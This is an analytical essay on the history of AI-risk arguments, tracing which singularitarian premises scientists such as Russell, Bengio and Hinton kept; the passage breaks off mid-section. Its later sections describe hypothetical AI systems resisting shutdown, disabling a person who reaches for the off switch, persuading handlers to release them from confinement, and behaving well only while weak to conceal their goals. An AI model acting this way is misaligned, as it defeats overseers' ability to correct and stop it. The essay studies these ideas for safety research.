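# Which singularitarian premises about AI risk established scientists kept and which they dropped

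## The singularitarian case and the scientists who came to AI risk later

Two groups of people have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe for humanity, and they arrived more than a decade apart. The first were transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human bodies, minds and lifespans. Around 2000, some of them began to prepare for superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Two of them, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, did the most to work out why it might go badly. The argument they developed between 2001 and 2014 is the older case. The second group consists of scientists already known for their work in mainstream AI research or other fields. They began to discuss the danger publicly in 2014, and did so in larger numbers from 2023. The best known are Stephen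 Hawking, Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They can be called "converts" for convenience, though the word fits some better than others.

The singularitarian case for AI risk came with other beliefs about the settlement of space, minds running on computers, and a utopia within reach. The scientists who came to AI risk later talk little about these. They may have rejected those beliefs, never needed them, or kept more of them than they let on. Which of these is true matters to anyone weighing the argument, because a false premise undermines it only if the conclusion depends on that premise.

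### Transhumanism and the Singularity

Transhumanists regard human nature as unfinished. They hope for much longer and healthier lives, sharper minds and better control of their moods. Many also hope for space colonies and for uploading, or running a person's mind on a computer by copying the structure of the brain. Transhumanists need not be optimists, and they wrote early about how the technologies they hoped for might also wipe out humanity, partly because extinction would prevent everything they wanted.

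The Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, together with the upheaval that believers expect to follow. The term was popularized by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who had tried to extrapolate technology forward and found that he couldn't do so past the point where minds greater than ours appeared. The blog post *Is the singularity near?* (2006) quotes his 1993 forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had described how such intelligence could arise. A machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same again. Later writers called this recursive self-improvement.

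### The Singularitarian Principles

An existing definition made a Singularitarian anyone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky, then aged twenty, wanted a word for people who did more than expect the Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian more strictly, as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and works to that end. This definition excludes anyone who thinks the Singularity is certain but dreads it, which rules out most of the scientists who came to AI risk later.

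Yudkowsky marked four of the nine principles as definitional. A Singularitarian must believe in the Singularity, actively work towards it, regard it as a natural, non-mystical event triggered by technology, and want it for everyone, not as a private ascent. Under the last requirement, Globalism, Yudkowsky allowed that a Singularitarian might expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity, so long as she expected to die along with everybody else.

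The other five principles are descriptive. Yudkowsky held that evidence could refute any of them and leave the core intact, so the habit of separating necessary beliefs from optional ones began inside the movement. One optional belief is Apotheosis, the hope that every human being will grow endlessly in intelligence and strength of personality, without dying. Yudkowsky conceded that this future might be unattainable. He thought the most common way to miss it was for superintelligences to have no particular reason to be fond of people, in which case they would break us up for spare atoms. That is very nearly the older case for AI risk, but at this stage it did not alarm him. He suggested that perhaps the superintelligences would be right, and people clever enough to follow the reasoning would agree and consent to die.

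Nonsuppression is the principle that Singularitarians do not use coercion to stop a technology. Yudkowsky applied it even to nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of single molecules, which he opposed banning or regulating although he expected it to lead inevitably to a short war across the whole planet. He compared the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each pursue their own advantage both end up worse off. If everyone tries to suppress the technology they personally fear, he argued, all the factions lose. He also argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, that a law against nanotechnology would lay the groundwork for laws against AI, and that nobody understands the future well enough to steer it by shutting technologies down. He accepted efforts to keep a dangerous technology from spreading, but considered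 it suicide to prevent its development. For AI policy, the principle implied developing AI quickly and without regulation.

Yudkowsky discussed extinction under a further principle, Solidarity, where he made two arguments. The first was that someone will sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and since a superintelligence can at least have a conscience, humanity's best chance of survival is to create the Singularity as fast as possible. (Delay would also leave people now alive to die of old age.) A cautious reader could accept this argument if the risk estimates behind it were right. The second argument didn't depend on estimates. Yudkowsky wrote that even if we knew any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less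 pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He ranked this outcome well below Apotheosis, but in the founding document of singularitarianism he still promoted superhuman AI while treating extinction as a risk worth running.

Yudkowsky's views do not appear settled in the text, though. Its extended edition dates from January 2000, with revisions up to 19 April 2001. In it, he recalls having once been sure that "superintelligent" implied "super-ethical". He says the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated".

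### From promotion to warning

Two months later, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the complication in full in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which treated a good outcome as something designers have to achieve and may not. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it. Friendly AI means AI that is advanced enough to make plans in the real world and that benefits people and does not harm them.

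Two assumptions shape the whole design problem. The first is that AIs may far surpass the human level very quickly, since they can rewrite themselves, add hardware, and run on transistors that switch far faster than neurons fire. The second, which follows from the first, is that designers should rely on nothing that works only while the AI is limited or deceived, and should assume that they cannot restrain it by force. Yudkowsky wrote that what was at stake was "simply, the future of humanity".

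In one example from the document, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI turns the entire solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky attributed the example to a sceptic and replied hopefully that everybody who hears it immediately recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood the judgement behind that reaction might need no crude safeguards. Later writers reused versions of the example, mostly without his optimism.

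Bostrom gave the worry its philosophical form. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cripple its potential. In one 2003 paper, he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In another, he estimated how many lives a civilisation spread across the stars could support, and concluded that avoiding extinction matters far more than spreading quickly. This argument rests on what came to be known as astronomical stakes, the value of all the future lives that extinction would prevent. It has its full force only on an impersonal view of ethics, which also counts the lives of people who may never exist. On the rival person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who already exist or will exist anyway matters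 morally.

In 2008, Yudkowsky restated the danger for academic readers in a chapter on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in the summer of 2014. *The Doomsday Invention*, The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, opened with the curious fact that the book had become a bestseller.

### The converts

The first eminent scientists to speak up did so in May 2014, shortly before the book came out and while a Hollywood film about an uploaded scientist was in cinemas. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article by Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. The four openly drew on the older case. They credited Good and Vinge by name for the idea of machines that repeatedly improve their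 own design, and complained that little serious research on the danger went on outside four non-profit institutes, two of which were MIRI and Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute. None of the four described a change of mind. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were not new to the subject, since they already sat on the advisory board of another of the institutes they praised, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014).

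The word "convert" fits Russell worst. He wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a reader's guide to the third edition (2009), lists mentions of the Singularity on page 12 and Friendly AI on page 27. A section near the end of the book covers the ethics and risks of AI. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), that section begins with five short discussions of problems such as lost jobs and lost accountability. Its last and longest discussion considers the possibility that success in AI might mean the end of the human race. Russell and Norvig also summarise Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which argues that designers should build friendliness in from the start and allow for flawed designs and for a machine that keeps learning. Russell had therefore read the older case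 and taught it to students five years before he campaigned on it.

Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology, came to AI risk just as gradually. By his own account, he has read LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky founded, since 2009. His book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) treated AI as one item in what he calls, in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, a smorgasbord of transformative technologies, and he now considers its AI chapter badly out of date. By May 2025, in *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"), Häggström (2025) ranked AI above climate change and every other issue in both size and urgency.

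Hinton came to AI risk late. He had spent half a century working on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, when he left Google in May 2023. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat of AI wiping out humanity. He was shaken by PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. For 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed that brains were better than anything he was building, but now he suspected that digital intelligence might be superior. Brown reported that month, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, that his age was also a factor in his decision to leave. Hinton has never been very precise about the odds. He first declined to give Lazarus a number, then said that someone with very little understanding of two alternatives should say 50 per cent.

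Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun, left the fullest record of how his views changed. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that the topic had interested him for about a decade. He read and assessed the manuscript of Russell's general book on the subject, *Human Compatible*, before it came out in 2019. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023, he recalled that he had followed the argument intellectually but carried on as before, because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its successes impressed him more. GPT-4 showed progress on deliberate reasoning, which he had thought current methods lacked, apparently without any new design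 principle. He lowered his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also writes of a grandchild, then 20 months old, and of how painful it was to question the value of his own work.

Bengio knew the argument in 2019 but changed his mind only after seeing the AI systems of 2022 and 2023. A language model that reasons better than expected is evidence about how soon AI will match people and how capable it will be. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a system would act against people's interests. On that question, Bengio relied on reasoning that had been available for years and had reached him through a reader of Yudkowsky. His change of mind is therefore better evidence about the timing of advanced AI than about whether people can control it. A list of scientists who changed their minds also omits those who saw the same systems and did not. LeCun,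 the third Turing laureate, says that today's AI systems pose no catastrophic risk. Bengio himself has since become more optimistic. He told Fortune (2026) that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier and is now very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his view the most. He had criticized singularity talk since about 1999. The blog post *Hofstadter on AI* records him saying he was glad that AI had a very long way to go and that he found the visions of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophet of the Singularity, deeply pessimistic about the human mind. In 2023 he told Kim in the podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter* that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to need hundreds of years to approach human thought. His doubts grew over some twenty years as AI advanced in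 chess, then Go, then translation. Language models finally overturned his view, partly because he would never have guessed that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals run in only one direction.

Hofstadter's main fear differs somewhat from the others'. He fears that AI will eclipse people, leaving them as insignificant beside their successors as cockroaches are beside us, and in low moments he came close to feeling that we would deserve it. He called it only conceivable that AI would destroy humanity. Two years later he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that a Singularity is "very possible". In the 1990s he had written an essay titled "Who will be we, in 2493?" and soon changed the year to 2093, and he now wonders about 2033.

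Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing, made a smaller shift when he took a year's leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Only months before, according to Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he had thought AI ethics and AI safety were more or less the same field. The loudest warnings of 2026, by contrast, have come from people in the field who were already concerned and have grown more worried. In September Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on alignment (the effort to make AI do what people intend) and had long expected a fairly gradual and safe transition, said he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported this alongside Hinton's view that a 10% risk of extinction is "a not unreasonable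 estimate". The same week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%.

### Eight premises

The singularitarian case can be divided into eight premises. On a first reading, the scientists who came to AI risk later kept three of them, loosened one and dropped four. That reading relies heavily on what these scientists leave out in public, and not mentioning a premise is weak evidence of rejecting it. In their 2014 article, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek considered an "explosive transition" possible and ranked the end of war, disease and poverty high among the things AI might bring, which gives some reason to doubt that reading.

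| Premise | What it claims | First reading |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People could reach a state in which they can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. | Kept |
| Instrumental subgoals | Whatever its final goal, a capable system has reason to stay switched on and gain resources, because these help with nearly any goal. | Kept |
| Capability gap | AI systems will come to exceed people in ability by a wide margin, and the margin gives them power. | Kept |
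| Fast takeoff | AI improving AI will lead from roughly human level to superintelligence in days, weeks or months. | Loosened |
| Cosmic endowment | A surviving civilisation could use the matter and energy of the reachable universe, so extinction would forfeit an astronomical number of lives. | Dropped |
| Uploading | People could live on as software, by copying the structure of their brains onto computers. | Dropped |
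| Utopia | A friendly superintelligence would put an end to death, pain and want. | Dropped |
| Unorthodox decision theory | A rational agent should choose as though its choice also settled what its copies do and what accurate predictors expect of it. | Dropped |

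## Loss of control, the premise both groups share

Loss of control is the first premise the scientists kept. In this scenario, someone builds a very capable AI system whose goals differ from what people want, and by the time people notice, they can no longer correct it or switch it off. The transhumanists and the scientists agree on that outline but differ over where the wrong goals come from, what makes the system hard to correct, and who is likely to build it.

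### Yudkowsky and Bostrom's version

Bostrom summarized the older case in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the paper that introduced the paperclip maker. He saw no good reason to dismiss the chance that superintelligence would arrive within the lifetime of some people then alive. A superintelligence's goals need not match people's, he argued, so its designers would have to choose its top goal, which could be as arbitrary as making paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he named this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

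The next premise is that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could defeat any attempt to stop it, because it would plan better than people and invent technologies they lack. Locking it in an isolated computer with only a text screen might not help, because it might persuade its handlers to let it out. As preliminary evidence, Bostrom cited an experiment in which Yudkowsky tested this kind of confinement.

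Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence would keep whatever goal it started with. An agent whose goal is X judges each option by how much X it will produce, and changing its goal to Y would usually produce less X. Bostrom offered this as good news because an AI that starts out friendly would stay friendly. But the same reasoning applies to an AI that starts out with a mistake in its goals, so well-meaning programmers might get no chance to repair it. Yudkowsky (2006) also located the danger in the builders' errors, and opened the draft of his chapter on global risk by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

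Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the premise about motives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interview in which she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. Bengio answers that a system can understand what we want and still not do it, much as corporations understand the purpose of a law and look for loopholes anyway. His answer shows that understanding does not guarantee obedience, but not how often a system would understand what we want and fail to do it. The orthogonality thesis does not settle that either, because it is a claim about which minds are possible.

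### Russell's version of 2014

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) replied to sceptics in an Edge.org discussion of Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. Edge.org had opened the discussion with questions from Bostrom's new book, and most contributors were unimpressed by the danger. Russell pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell did not think this proved anything about AI. He asked only for a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal, and he conceded that people had made many unconvincing ones, particularly those in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil.

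His own argument does not depend on such an awakening. AI researchers try to build machines that make good decisions, meaning decisions whose expected outcomes score highly on a utility function, a numerical measure of how desirable each outcome is. A human designer supplies that function, and it may not match human values, which are very hard to define. A sufficiently capable machine will also try to stay switched on and gain resources so that it can finish its task.

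Russell then explained why a small omission from the objective can do great damage. If the objective depends on only *k* of an outcome's *n* variables, a system that optimises it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

In a simple example, an AI system divides 100 units of water a day between a dam's turbines (*t*) and the river below (*r*), so *t* + *r* = 100. Its designer told it to maximise electricity, which rises with *t*, but forgot to mention the river. The best solution is *t* = 100 and *r* = 0, which leaves the riverbed dry. The system does this without malice, because water left in the river adds nothing to its objective. A weaker system that starts from a 60–40 split and improves it by trial and error might stop at 70–30, so the same faulty objective does more harm in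 a more capable system. Adding *r* to the objective protects this river, but the designer has to think of every such variable in advance. Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for.

The example also assumes that the system maximises. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked this assumption in a 2016 talk by describing his roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* concedes that people are not maximisers and that engineers may be able to build AI with similarly limited ambitions. It argues that they are unlikely to do so by default, because maximisation is easier to specify than laziness and a company can earn more from a system that does more. That seems right about the incentives, but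 it makes the premise partly a prediction about what companies will choose to build.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) turns the argument into a criticism of his own field. He calls giving machines a fixed objective the "standard model" of AI, and considers it a mistake that makes loss of control almost inevitable once such machines become capable enough and leave the laboratory. He proposes that machines pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. If a person reaches for the off switch, such a machine infers that its plan was probably bad, so under certain assumptions it has no incentive to resist. But the person may be reaching for the switch by mistake, and Russell lists human irrationality among the open problems.

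In 2003 Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal so that its goal would be stable. Russell, despite his debt to Bostrom, thinks that stability is the problem. If he is right, loss of control comes from a design choice that engineers can reverse, and it need not follow from intelligence itself.

### Bengio's version of 2023

Bengio's blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published just before his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets out his argument as hypotheses and claims. The first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass people, since it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far faster than anyone. If both hold, someone could build a superintelligent AI that sets and pursues its own goals.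 Bengio calls such a system "potentially rogue" unless its goals guarantee that it will avoid harming humanity.

Bengio admits that this last step follows more or less from his definitions. Because it includes the word "potentially", the conclusion is only that someone could build a system that could cause a catastrophe. He describes several ways this might happen. In one, people ask an AI to fix climate change without explaining clearly enough what counts as harm, and it designs a virus that kills much of the population. In another, armies and companies give their systems more autonomy because autonomous systems win. He adds that a slight mismatch between human intentions and an AI's goals might do little harm between equals but a great deal when one side is far more powerful. In the FAQ, he argues that subgoals nobody wrote down can also emerge during training, and seem to have done so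 in GPT-4. Russell's 2014 argument fits a machine whose designer wrote out its objective, so Bengio's version covers today's language models better.

Bengio considers deliberate misuse the simplest route to loss of control. Once a recipe for a dangerous system is widely available, one or a few people who want to kill on a huge scale could follow it. Knowing how to build a safe system wouldn't prevent this. Bengio is quite confident that engineers could build a superhuman AI that is safe because it only answers questions and has no goals of its own. But someone could write a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and acts on the answers, as Auto-GPT, an early agent program, did with ChatGPT.

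The deliberate builder was not a new idea. Bostrom had worried in 2003 about creators who build a superintelligence to serve only themselves, and Russell mentions a "Dr. Evil" who removes the safety catch. Bengio's contribution was to give such people a separate term in an explicit estimate of the risk. In the FAQ he asks readers to assign four probabilities, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its rules:

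- **PA** is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI, one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- **PB** is the probability, given A, that someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **PC** is the probability, given A, that someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
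- **PD** is the probability, given A and at least one of B and C, that existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, which equals one minus the chance that neither does. Suppose, for illustration, that PA, PB and PC are each 0.5 and PD is 0.6. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the chance of at least one is 0.75. The defences fail with probability 0.4. The result is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 15%. This is the probability of a catastrophe, not of extinction alone, because Bengio also counts the death of a large fraction of humanity and severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic.

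If nobody ever built a misaligned system by accident (PC = 0), the risk would fall only from 15% to 10%, because some people would still build one deliberately. The remaining risk may be lower than that, since well-aligned AI could also strengthen the defences and raise PD. The formula treats B and C as independent. With the same inputs, the risk would be 10% if they always occurred together and 20% if they never did.

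Bengio writes that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of a thousand would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. If each person with access is an equal and independent source of danger, a 15% risk would fall to about 0.03%. That condition is doubtful because a restriction would mostly exclude hobbyists and small firms, while the armies and large companies that Bengio expects to race each other would probably keep their access.

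He also explains why people couldn't just unplug the system. It might gain power too fast to stop or too gradually for anyone to notice. Software is easy to copy, so there may be no single machine to turn off. Some people may depend on its services so heavily that they would resist turning it off.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

These worries are older than transhumanism as an organised movement. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, which Russell quotes, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning Turing gave that year, that even if we kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, we should feel greatly humbled as a species. This second worry is closer to Hofstadter's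 than to Bengio's.

Turing did not explain why the machines would work against us. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came much closer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular view that a machine can only do what people have put into it. Programs that learned to play checkers were already beating their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He imagined a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons and trains on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but sacrifice national survival. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

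This is the problem of the misspecified objective that Russell described 54 years later, and both used the stories of the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie. Wiener's argument also assumes less, because the machine only has to act faster than people can understand what it is doing, as when a driver sees a wall too late to brake. It doesn't have to be more intelligent than people or resist being switched off.

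I. J. Good added the idea that a machine might resist human control. He is best known for the intelligence explosion, but *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, also quotes two less familiar passages. In 1959 Good wrote that such an explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he wrote that keeping someone ready to switch off the machine might not be enough, because it could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980.

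The transhumanists traced their case to the same source. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Singularity Institute's summary of its argument by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's 1965 proposal. So both groups inherited the premise from mathematicians and computer scientists, and the question is whether the scientists of 2014 and 2023 received it directly or through the transhumanists.

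Russell's and Bengio's citations are mixed evidence of how much they took from the singularitarians. In 2014 Russell credited "Omohundro, Bostrom, and others" with the more substantial arguments. Steve Omohundro had written an influential paper on the drives that advanced AI systems would tend to share. In 2022 Russell introduced the problem by citing Turing and quoted Bostrom only once, near the end, for a phrase about the importance of the task. Bengio cites Russell's *Human Compatible* on the lack of strong safety guarantees, and cites Bostrom only to reject global surveillance as a remedy. Yet one of Bengio's examples is an AI that turns most of the planet into computing hardware, a smaller version of the example Yudkowsky discussed in 2001. Bengio attributes such examples to "the AI safety literature", and for many years transhumanists wrote much of it.

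Citations are imperfect evidence of influence, because a scientist who wants colleagues to listen has good reason to quote Turing rather than a philosopher who writes about uploading. Most likely, the idea of a misspecified objective came from the scientists' own tradition, while the developed account of why a machine would resist correction reached them mainly through Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Good had seen part of that account in 1970, but his colleagues did not take it up. Russell complains that AI researchers have seldom written about what happens if the field succeeds.

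### The objection from transhumanist origins

Some critics think this ancestry discredits the argument. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism and singularitarianism, and traced those movements to eugenics. On such a view, a scientist who warns of loss of control is repeating transhumanist beliefs in more respectable words. Cegłowski made a related complaint in his talk, which MIRI summarises as saying that people who take superintelligence seriously soon acquire a string of other bizarre beliefs and something like a new religion. People have often expected the world to change completely within their lifetimes, and most of them were wrong.

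MIRI replies that the history of human error is little evidence about machines. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers on those grounds would have lost. An idea's odd reputation is reasonable evidence against it until one has examined the argument, which should then count for much more. People can also accept one belief in a cluster without accepting the others. For example, someone can think it important to align AI with human interests and also think that settling the galaxy would be a waste of effort.

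The reply refutes the claim that transhumanist origins make the premise false. Wiener's argument gives the same reason for worry without any hope of uploading or immortality, so the premise can't depend on those hopes. But while readers can verify that the optimal dam leaves the river dry, they can't verify PD in the same way. A reader who borrows a number for it is relying on someone's judgement, so the background of the people who supply that judgement still matters. Those who expected a Singularity had more reason than others to spend years imagining how one might go wrong, so the literature probably contains more paths to disaster than ways in which people might keep control.

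People in the two groups also drew different policies from the premise. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that humanity would minimise its overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because a superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology. Bengio, who accepts much the same account of how people might lose control, wants to restrict access to the most powerful systems and thinks slower progress might be good. Transhumanist hopes seem to have affected Bostrom's recommendations more than his account of the danger.

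Russell and Bengio had read the older writers or people who drew on them, so the agreement of famous scientists is not independent confirmation. MIRI's reply listed reputable people, including Hinton, to show that the idea looked respectable, but Hinton was not yet taking the threat seriously.

Gebru also complains that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI does now and serves people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this argument step by step and found no evidence that such talk had caused the surge of investment. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and that may also matter to readers who care about where arguments come from. Gebru's complaint is about the effects of discussing loss of control, so it could be entirely correct even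 if the danger were real.

### The premise in 2026

For most of its history the premise concerned hypothetical machines, but AI companies now assess it for systems they have built. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Anthropic's models might act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They rated the risk from the models in use in the summer of 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment by outside evaluators of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

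In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" as of July. In a review published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that this rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version of the review.

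METR's reasoning fits the premise as Russell and Bengio state it, since both expect the danger to grow with capability. The reasoning doesn't show that today's models have goals that conflict with human interests. But it is reassuring mainly because the models are limited, and Anthropic and its competitors are working to remove those limits.

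## Instrumental subgoals and the pursuit of power

The second premise the scientists kept explains why a machine might resist correction, which would make it much easier for people to lose control of it. An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Hinton's usual example is a traveller who has to get to an airport to reach Europe. A final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake, like being in Europe.

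Staying alive can be a goal in itself or a means to another goal. People and animals have a survival instinct, which makes them fear death whatever else they are planning. The premise does not assume that machines have this instinct. If a machine can plan, and can finish its task only while it is running, it has a reason to keep running until the task is done. Engineers can leave out an instinct, but to remove this reason they have to change the goal or how the machine plans.

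### From Omohundro's drives to the convergence thesis

Steve Omohundro opened *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot built only to play good chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Being turned off would stop it from winning games, and more computing power would help it find better moves. Omohundro assumed a system that always chooses what it expects to serve its goals best, and concluded that it would try to improve itself, reason consistently, keep its goals from changing, prevent its measure of success from being faked, protect itself and acquire resources. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

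Bostrom turned the list into a general claim in his 2012 paper on the superintelligent will. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He named five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that may not mind being replaced because it expects others to carry on its project.

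The convergence thesis complements Bostrom's other thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If convergence holds, people can predict some of what a superintelligence will do without knowing its goals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI will behave well while it is weak, whether or not its goals are good, because cooperating with people is then the best way to achieve them. If he is right, good behaviour in a test is poor evidence about the goals of a system clever enough to recognise the test.

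### The robot that fetches coffee

In Russell's version of the argument, the one most people remember, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to stay alive even if nobody gave it that goal. He states this as a simple Markov decision process, a standard model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, where each action is likely to lead and the reward it brings.

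In a simple model, the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise. A person in the room will switch it off before it delivers the coffee with probability *p*, but the robot can press a button that disables the person without reducing its reward. Its expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − *p* if it doesn't, so pressing is optimal for any *p* above zero, even one in a million.

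Either of two small additions can make pressing the button a bad choice. If the designers subtract a penalty *h* for harming someone, pressing yields 1 − *h*, and the robot presses only when *p* is greater than *h*. If people fight back and stop the robot with probability *q*, pressing yields 1 − *q*, and the robot presses only when *p* is greater than *q*. But a robot with a penalty for harming people can still lock the door between the person and the switch, unless the designers anticipated that.

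### What Turner and colleagues proved

One toy example doesn't show that the behaviour is common. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and four co-authors tried to find out how common it is. They defined the power of a situation, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. They asked for how many of those goals the optimal choice is to move towards situations with more power.

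Suppose an agent can let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best policy is to stay on. If staying on gave the agent nine outcomes to choose from, the share of assignments that favour it would rise from three quarters to nine tenths. Turner and his co-authors proved more generally that, in environments with suitable symmetries, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour keeping more options open, provided that the agent cares enough about the long run.

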